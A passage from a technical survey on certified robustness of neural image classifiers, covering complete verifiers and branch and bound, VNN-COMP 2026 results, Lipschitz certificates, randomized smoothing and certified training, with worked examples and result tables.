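Setting δ = 1 forces h₂ = z, and setting δ = 0 forces h₂ = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches the ball for an input with a negative margin. If it proves that none exists, the network is robust. If δ could take fractional values, these constraints would allow exactly the region under the line in the linear bound, so the two methods differ only in whether δ must be a whole number.

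The solver needs a range for every unit before it starts, and tight ranges make it much faster. According to Kwiatkowska and Zhang, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built starts with fast interval arithmetic and computes tighter ranges only where they would help.

Reluplex, published in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for problems with only linear constraints, to handle ReLU units. It lets the values of some units be temporarily wrong and then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit active and one with it inactive, only when that unit keeps going wrong.

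Most of today's leading verifiers use branch and bound, which combines quick bounds with splitting:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample with an attack such as PGD. If one turns up, the network is not robust.
3. If neither works, split the problem, either by fixing one unstable unit as active or inactive or by cutting the range of one input in half.
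4. Bound each part separately, drop the parts with positive bounds, and go on splitting the rest.

Once the verifier has fixed every unit as active or inactive in some part of the region, the network is linear there and an exact answer is easy to compute, so for ReLU networks the procedure always finishes in principle. Its running time depends on which unit it splits first. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a rule for choosing the split with the largest estimated improvement to the bound.

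A split also adds a constraint that can tighten the bounds. In the inactive case above, x₁ can't exceed x₂. Since x₁ is at least 0.31, x₂ must be too, and the margin is at least 0.62 rather than 0.32. The proof didn't need the tighter bound here, but in a deep network such tightening can avoid many further splits. β-CROWN builds these constraints into fast linear bounds, and the verifier α,β-CROWN combines it with α-CROWN.

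### Why some networks defeat every verifier

With k unstable units, there are 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive, so 40 units give about a trillion. Branch and bound usually examines only a tiny fraction of these, but nobody has a method that is fast on every network. There is good reason to doubt that one exists, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for all ReLU networks would also give a fast method for many famous problems for which researchers have found none in decades.

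One problem on that list is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of clauses such as "a or b or not c". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems made by turning such formulas into networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One way to encode the example clause is the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Other units have to rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this, since it is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero, so a verifier that determines whether such an input exists also determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

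NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be easy to verify. Four verifiers in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these problems, some of which had as many as 100 variables. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that an exact mixed-integer verifier needs little time for networks trained with a certification method and much more for ordinarily trained ones.

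A verifier can avoid exponential running time by using only linear bounds and never splitting. Many such methods enclose each ReLU in a simple convex shape, and successive methods used slightly tighter shapes. The tightest convex shape around a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the line used earlier and below by 0 and z. Salman and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can give a tighter bound than using the full triangle for every unit. They also proved that the same limit applies to the methods several other teams had published that solve the dual problem.

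Salman and colleagues then computed that best possible bound for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. It was only slightly better than the bounds from a much faster existing method. The smallest adversarial change that PGD could find was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius that the best bound could prove safe. PGD may miss smaller changes, which could explain part of this gap. But where exact answers were available, most of the gap remained between the best bound and the exact answer, so the triangles caused much of the looseness.

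The two-unit network has the same problem at ε = 0.19. The line above h₂ is already the top edge of the triangle, so no better choice of line could have raised the bound above −0.02. Raising it requires a method that does more than tighten the shape around each unit, such as splitting or adding constraints that tie several units together, known as cutting planes. α,β-CROWN uses both.

### Certificates from a limit on how fast scores change

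A different kind of proof doesn't follow the ball through the network at all. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the scores can change:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

If the whole list of scores moves by a Euclidean distance d, the difference between any two of them, and so any margin, changes by at most √2 × d, with the extreme case being one score rising and the other falling by the same amount. The attacker therefore has to move the input by at least the margin divided by √2·L before the prediction can change:

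$$\text{certified } \ell_2 \text{ radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where the margin is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, states the same rule in terms of a constant K for the margin itself: an input is certified at radius ε if its margin exceeds εK.

For the two-unit network L is √2, so √2·L is 2 and the certified radius at (0.5, 0.2) is 0.4/2 = 0.2. That is exactly the distance to the nearest input where the scores tie, (0.5, 0). The formula underestimates the distance at (0.2, 0.5), where h₂ is inactive. The margin there is 0.7, which gives a certified radius of 0.35, but the nearest tie is about 0.495 away. This happens because L has to be large enough for the steepest part of the network, and the margin changes more slowly around this input.

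Once L is known, a certificate takes one run of the network and one division. Finding an L that is both valid and small is harder. The usual method multiplies the limits for each layer. If ten layers can each double a distance, L is 1,024, and the picture of a cat with a margin of 0.7 gets a certified radius of about 0.0005. Researchers therefore build the limit into the network's design or training. With L held at 1, the same margin gives a certified radius of 0.495, slightly below the 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

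The formula also depends on the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image extends to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, so certifying the whole ball with this formula would require a margin of about 2.46, even with L at 1.

Leino shows that even a perfect value of L can leave robust inputs uncertified when the network is built from ReLUs or other piecewise-linear units. In such a network, the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. The points at distance ε from a corner form a rounded surface, but the edge of the region that a Lipschitz certificate covers is made of flat pieces. The two surfaces therefore differ near corners, and the gap between them grows with the number of dimensions. If d flat pieces meet at right angles and each moves outward by ε, they meet again at a distance of ε√d from the old corner, which is 10ε when d = 100.

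A bigger network can reduce the loss by approximating the curve with many small flat pieces, but it then uses some of its capacity only to make certification easier. But Leino also proves that for any class boundary that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce, some function with the same boundary has certificates that are exactly right. Leino concludes that smooth units may be the right approach.

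In early 2023, Leino reported that the best certified accuracy of deterministic ℓ2 methods on CIFAR-10 had stayed at about 60% for some time, while undefended networks exceeded 95% clean accuracy. Earlier work that Leino cites found the classes far enough apart for a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier to exist at the radii researchers use, so the gap is not inherent in the data.

### How far verifiers had got by 2026

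The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every entry on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and giving up earns nothing, so a verifier that guessed would soon have a negative score. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best entry on each set of problems gets 100, which makes every set count equally.

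The main track in 2026 had 24 sets with 3,373 problems in all. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the first five verifiers and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that came ninth:

| Verifier | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved | Share solved | Answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
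| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Of the problems it solved in 2026, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting at all. It still solved almost half of the problems, most of them by finding counterexamples. It produced 544 proofs, so most of the winner's proofs needed more than quick linear bounds.

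On a set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, NeuralSAT solved 963, but the organisers marked another 86 answers as wrong. The penalty brought its total to −3,270 points, and its score for the set was zero.

An AI system wrote most of Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier. Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, and Doug Wehbe made it at Stony Brook University over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They say it combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a fast branch-and-bound solver that may be new. Vibecheck beat several verifiers that research groups had developed over many years and, unlike the winner, had no answers marked wrong.

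The share of problems solved differs from certified accuracy because the people who propose problems often choose hard ones. For two of the image sets, they removed every picture that basic CROWN could handle. Results on a full test set better reflect everyday use. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or about 5%, and on 14.33% of cases for the worst network.

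The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size was a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the largest network, the image classifier VGG-16. In some of those problems the attacker could change only one pixel, and in others every pixel. On two small vision transformers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it solved only 123 of 200 problems, even though the radius was 1/255. Transformers multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, and these operations are much harder to bound than ReLUs.

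Verification of small networks has improved considerably. A standard set of 186 problems uses 45 networks of 300 units each, which output turning advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Verifying large networks often takes too much memory. Duong et al., in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, cut a network into parts and verify them one after another. The proof for each part assumes limits on that part's inputs, which the proof for the previous part must guarantee. Of 140 properties across seven networks, this approach verified nearly seven times as many as the best existing verifiers.

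All of these counts depend on the verifiers being sound, which the competition can test only in part. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. An entry therefore loses points for a false proof only if another entry finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got full marks. Those proofs may be correct, but a false one would probably have gone unnoticed, because the people who built the set had already removed nearly every image that a strong attack could break. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other sets as wrong.

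*SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents a way to catch such errors. The researchers trained networks to contain known counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. A verifier that claims to prove there is no counterexample where one is known to exist must have a bug. Their tests exposed bugs in several leading verifiers. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of this kind, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, and α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer that year was on this benchmark.

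A more thorough remedy would be for verifiers to output proofs that a much simpler program could check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, no matter who or what wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require it.

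## Guarantees from adding random noise

Tracking a ball of inputs through every layer takes more computation as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids this layer-by-layer analysis by using only the network's outputs. It adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common class. If that class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the original input can change the result.

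### How far the winner is safe

The original network f is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where every entry of x gets its own random number η from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is heavy noise.

Suppose that f assigns a noisy copy to the top class with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns the top class for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

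$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Since 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels at least 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat". The other classes share at most 10%, so the radius R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. At 99% the radius would be 1.16, and at 60% only 0.13.

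### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The theorem assumes nothing about f except the two probabilities, so the proof has to hold for the worst network that fits them. In an example with two classes, f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat" and the other 10% "dog". An attacker who changes the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof then requires the largest share of the shifted cloud that f could label "dog".

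The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the answer. The worst "dog" region consists of the points where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one. At a displacement z from the original picture, the ratio of the two densities is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot z - \|\delta\|^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it, so the worst "dog" region is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary must be 0.64 from the picture to leave 90% of the original cloud on the "cat" side.

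If the attacker moves the picture 0.5 towards the boundary, the centre of the cloud is 0.14 from the boundary, and the share for "cat" falls to Φ(0.14/0.5), or 61%. If the attacker moves it 0.64, the centre reaches the boundary and the vote is tied.

A base classifier with exactly this boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. Cohen and colleagues were the first to prove this radius, after two other teams had proved smaller ones for the same method. The smoothed version of a real network may be robust well beyond R, but proving that would require more information about the network.

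The theorem is also closely related to Lipschitz certificates. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a quantity that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier is. The noise provides this limit, which other methods have to build into the network. With σ = 0.5, the rate is at most 2, so the input must move a distance of at least 0.64 for the quantity to fall from 1.28 to 0.

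### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true probability, using a method that gives too high a value in at most 0.1% of runs.
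4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a class chosen for doing well in one sample tends to look better in that sample than it is. The formula in the last step assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to a single other class.

If "cat" comes up 90,300 times in 100,000, the lower bound is about 0.900 and the radius is 0.64. With 903 times in 1,000, the estimate is the same, but the bound drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.57.

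Sampling also limits the largest radius anyone can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the true probability is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give figures that show this limit clearly. They used 10,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and the same pretrained network throughout. The table gives certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii:

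| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 28.58% | 11.22% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 19.34% | 10.30% |
| Chosen for each image | 68.34% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 19.85% | 7.62% |

With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.80, so certified accuracy is zero at a radius of 1.0. More noise raises this limit but obscures more of the image.

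The method in the last row chooses σ separately for each image to avoid this trade-off. Sun and colleagues proved that the theorem still holds if σ stays the same throughout the certified ball, and they formalized the proof in the proof checker Lean. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ and has its own certified radius, within which its choice doesn't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. This method did better than an earlier one that also adapts the noise to the image, but worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius in the table. Retraining the classifier raised the method's result at radius 0.5 to 45.27%, which is still lower than the result with fixed σ.

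### What the certificate covers

The 0.1% error probability refers to the noise drawn while computing the certificate. An unlucky draw can contain too many copies labelled "cat", which makes the lower bound on p_A too high and the radius too large. If the bound is correct, g gives the same answer everywhere in the ball, so the 0.1% is neither an attacker's success rate nor the share of inputs in the ball that are adversarial.

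Someone who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to about ten unsound certificates. Lowering the error probability to one in a million would make them much rarer and reduce the limit for 100,000 copies only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base network f may be as easy to fool as before, so a company that certified g but deployed f alone to save time would have no guarantee.

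No one can compute g exactly, because its definition uses the true probabilities. In practice, a vote over a limited number of noisy copies approximates it and abstains unless one class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that a vote of 100 copies abstained on 12% of images and a vote of 10,000 on 1%. They also note that an attacker inside the certified radius can't change g's answer but may be able to push the top class's share close to one half, so that the practical vote keeps abstaining.

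### The price of thousands of runs

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on a graphics card, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At that rate, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 64 days, and they certified 500. A prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds. The runs are independent, so a user can do them in parallel, as Cullen and colleagues note. That shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

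Small devices can do few runs in parallel. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with a formula that approximates how noise would spread the network's scores, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on such devices. The method then draws samples from the approximation and computes a confidence bound from them. The bound accounts for sampling error but not for any error in the approximation, so it is weaker evidence than a bound from real runs.

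In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee. They tune a fast test on unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack changes their prediction. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images using 2,000 runs per image, while the fast test approved 56.11% using 51, including 50 to choose the label. Because the 5% is an average over inputs, it gives no assurance about any particular image or class, whereas an ordinary smoothing certificate has a small error probability for each image.

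Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, compute a radius with a formula, without adding noise. They classify the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image, so the radius applies to those features. To convert it into a radius for the image, they need a limit on how fast the features can change as the image changes, a limit that smoothing doesn't require.

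### The trouble with many small changes

Gaussian noise gives guarantees in the ℓ2 norm, which imply only weak guarantees in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all d entries of an input by ε changes the input by ε√d in the ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3072 entries, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0115, or 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

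For an image with 3,072 entries, covering every change of up to 8/255 per entry requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. If "cat" gets 90% of the votes, that radius requires σ = 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 entries, so the radius rises to 12.2 and the same vote share requires σ = 9.5, enough noise to hide almost all of the picture.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might work for other norms. Three papers from 2020 found strong limits on this approach for ℓ∞, each under different assumptions.

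*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) considers noise that gives a guarantee for every base classifier whenever the top class leads by more than a fixed gap. The distribution of such noise must stay almost the same after any shift the attacker can make, since otherwise some base classifier could distinguish the shifted noise from the original and change its vote. The longest shifts in the ℓ∞ ball have length ε√d, so the variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels. Certifying ℓ2 robustness and dividing the radius by √d is therefore close to the best possible.

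*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a need for heavy noise does not by itself prove that the smoothed classifier will be inaccurate. Its own result limits the radius directly. If a certificate uses only the label probabilities under noise, the largest ℓ∞ radius with useful accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any noise distribution, even one that varies from input to input.

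*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that when the noise for every pixel is drawn independently from the same distribution, no choice of distribution does much better than a Gaussian as the dimension grows.

A larger picture can tolerate more noise, but its certified ℓ∞ radius is no larger. Suppose every pixel of a 56 × 56 picture becomes a 4 × 4 block of identical pixels. Averaging the 16 noisy values in each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius, which is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, stays the same. A better ℓ∞ certificate would have to use information about the network beyond its votes, which the theorems of Blum and colleagues and Yang and colleagues don't rule out.

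### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if the classifier recognizes noisy images. A classifier trained on clean images usually doesn't. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 28, more than forty times the certified radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

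A later method, denoised smoothing, puts a program that removes noise in front of an ordinary classifier. The guarantee is unaffected, because the theorem treats the two programs together as one base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model for this job. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they learn to do so from training pictures of the form

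$$\sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. For each noisy copy, the method works as follows:

1. Find the step of the diffusion model at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², so that the model expects the right amount of noise.
2. Multiply the noisy picture by √a to match the model's scale.
3. Run the model once to estimate the clean picture.
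4. Give the estimate to the classifier.

A diffusion model normally takes hundreds of steps to make a picture. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after a single denoising step. They argue that the noisy picture already contains all the available information about the original, and that each further step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a 2025 paper, likewise reports that extra denoising steps add variance.

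The single denoising step also introduces errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show that the cleaned picture equals the original plus the noise level σ times the model's error in estimating the noise. More noise therefore makes the cleaned pictures less like those the classifier was trained on. Their remedy resembles adversarial training. They adjust random noise to increase the classifier's error after denoising, then train the classifier on the result.

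### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at five ℓ2 radii, with σ in brackets. Some papers print only their best result at each radius, but σ can be worked out from the accuracy on clean images and the sampling limit. Cohen and colleagues list 19% at a radius of 2.0 under σ = 0.5, but with 100,000 copies that noise level can certify a radius of at most 1.9, so the table gives σ = 1.0 for this result.

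| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (0.25) | 37% (0.5) | 29% (0.5) | 19% (1.0) | 12% (1.0) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (0.25) | 54.3% (0.5) | 38.1% (0.5) | 29.5% (1.0) | 13.1% (1.0) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (0.5) | 64% (0.5) | 56% (0.5) | 40% (1.0) | 29% (1.0) |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 (σ of 0.5 or 1.0 for each image) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

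Carlini and colleagues combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, with no further training, and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 14 percentage points over the previous best. At a radius of 3.0, their method did worse than specially trained networks.

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested only 100 images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. That is too wide to show an improvement over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The gain at a radius of 1.5 is large compared with 2022, but *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already reported 53.0% at that radius.

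Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine noise with Lipschitz limits inside the network in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, but their method does less well at small radii. With σ = 0.25, they report 55.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. They also report 29.7% at radius 1.5, although ordinary smoothing with the same σ and 100,000 noisy copies can certify radii only up to 0.95. A Lipschitz certificate could in principle go further, but theirs relies on the claim that a stack of blocks, each of which can double a distance, can at most double it overall. That does not follow, because the limits of stacked blocks multiply.

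On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. With σ = 0.25 and a classifier adapted to denoised images, Carlini and colleagues (2022) certified 79.3% of the test images at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, compared with 69.6% and 62.8% for Hedayatnia and colleagues. Hedayatnia and colleagues did better at larger radii, certifying 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0, compared with 48.7% and 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image, so their result at 1.0 required a σ above 0.31, which means 0.5 or 1.0 among the levels they tested. The two teams also used different classifiers, and Carlini and colleagues' was trained on a much larger image collection before CIFAR-10, which may explain part of its lead at small radii.

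## How the two approaches compare on the same task

Gaussian smoothing gives its best certificates in the ℓ2 norm, so its figures can't be compared with most results from adversarial training. Researchers have tested both adversarial training and deterministic proofs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. In that setting, the leading network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the highest certified accuracy among the methods below is 40.39%. Much of that difference comes from the networks' vastly different sizes and training data rather than from the need for proof.

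### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins, and it rises whenever one of them falls. If a bounding method shows that each margin mⱼ stays above some value m̲ⱼ throughout the ball, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\ \le\ \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

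In the two-unit network from earlier, with ε = 0.12, the smallest margin in the ball is 0.16, so the worst-case loss is 0.62. Interval arithmetic guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.08, which gives an upper bound of 0.73 on the loss. This bound is above 0.69, so it does not prove robustness. Certified training adjusts the weights to lower the bound, and once it falls below 0.69, interval arithmetic alone proves that the network is robust at that input.

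Interval bounds on a deep network are very wide at first, so training starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually. For a final radius of 8/255, Melis and colleagues increased the radius over 120 of their 240 passes through the data.

### Why looser bounds train better

Tighter bounds certify more images on any fixed network, but training with them usually gives worse results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound. Interval bounds led to 86.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3, while the much tighter CROWN bounds led to 70.2%.

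They also proved that tighter bounds could not give worse results if training always found the best weights. When one bound is always tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one does, so the best network for it must score at least as high. The problem is therefore in how training searches for weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute it to tighter bounds that make the loss discontinuous or very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

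CROWN's jumps come from its choice of lower line for an unstable unit. In the version studied, the line is 0 if the negative part of the unit's input range is at least as long as the positive part, and otherwise it is the input z itself. If the range is −0.50 to 0.49, the line is 0, so the unit's lower bound is 0. If a tiny change in the weights then shifts the range to −0.49 to 0.50, the line becomes z and the lower bound drops to −0.49. The jump can't be predicted from the gradient just before it. Interval bounds on the same unit change only from (0, 0.49) to (0, 0.50).

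*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts this diagnosis and proposes smoothing the loss so that training can use tight bounds. The methods with the best results on ordinary ReLU networks still use interval bounds but combine them with different techniques.

### Mixing an attack with an interval bound

Training on interval bounds alone produces networks that are easy to certify but inaccurate. Four newer methods soften the interval loss with an attack:

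- SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point, then computes interval bounds for a small box around that point instead of the whole ball.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.
- CC-DIST, which De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced, adds a teacher, meaning an adversarially trained network whose internal features the new network (the student) learns to imitate.
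- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also has a teacher but uses only its output probabilities.

The AD-CERT loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student learns to give an attacked picture the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. If the teacher gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 20%, the student's target for the margin between them is log 3, or about 1.1. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, since its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues think a finite target may make the training problem smoother.

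A loss that mixes the attack loss with the interval bound is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose an attack on some image finds a loss of 0.1, the true worst case is 3.0, and the interval bound is 5.0. MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives a loss of about 0.15, which looks safe although the image is not robust. Any proof of robustness therefore has to come from a verifier after training.

### One design, trained both ways

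Melis and colleagues used the same seven-layer convolutional network for teacher and student, and trained both on the standard CIFAR-10 training images. For certification, they first ran AutoAttack. On the images where the attack failed, they tried proof methods that required more and more computation, ending with α,β-CROWN. The limit was 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
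|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 (ten images tried) |
| AD-CERT student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 (ten images tried) |
| AD-CERT student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

At 8/255, the student lost almost 20 points of clean accuracy but only 5.3 points of accuracy under attack. In return, nearly every image it classified correctly under AutoAttack was also proven robust. At 2/255, the drop in clean accuracy was about half as large.

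The teacher's "about 0" is weak evidence because an image that AutoAttack breaks can't be certified, so at 8/255 only about four of the ten images could have been. De Palma's much larger check on similar teachers, with 500 images and up to 600 seconds for each, certified 0.0% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 2/255, so the inability to certify such networks is well established. Even without a proof, the teacher may still be robust on most of the 41.99% of images that AutoAttack could not break.

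De Palma's own student and teacher at 8/255 differed in much the same way, by 23 points in clean accuracy and 5 under attack.

### Little movement at the larger radius

The table gives clean and certified accuracy for the main methods. All but SortNet use the same seven-layer design.

| Method | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 48.51% | 35.28% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
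| SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 77.86% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CC-DIST | 55.13% | 35.52% | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
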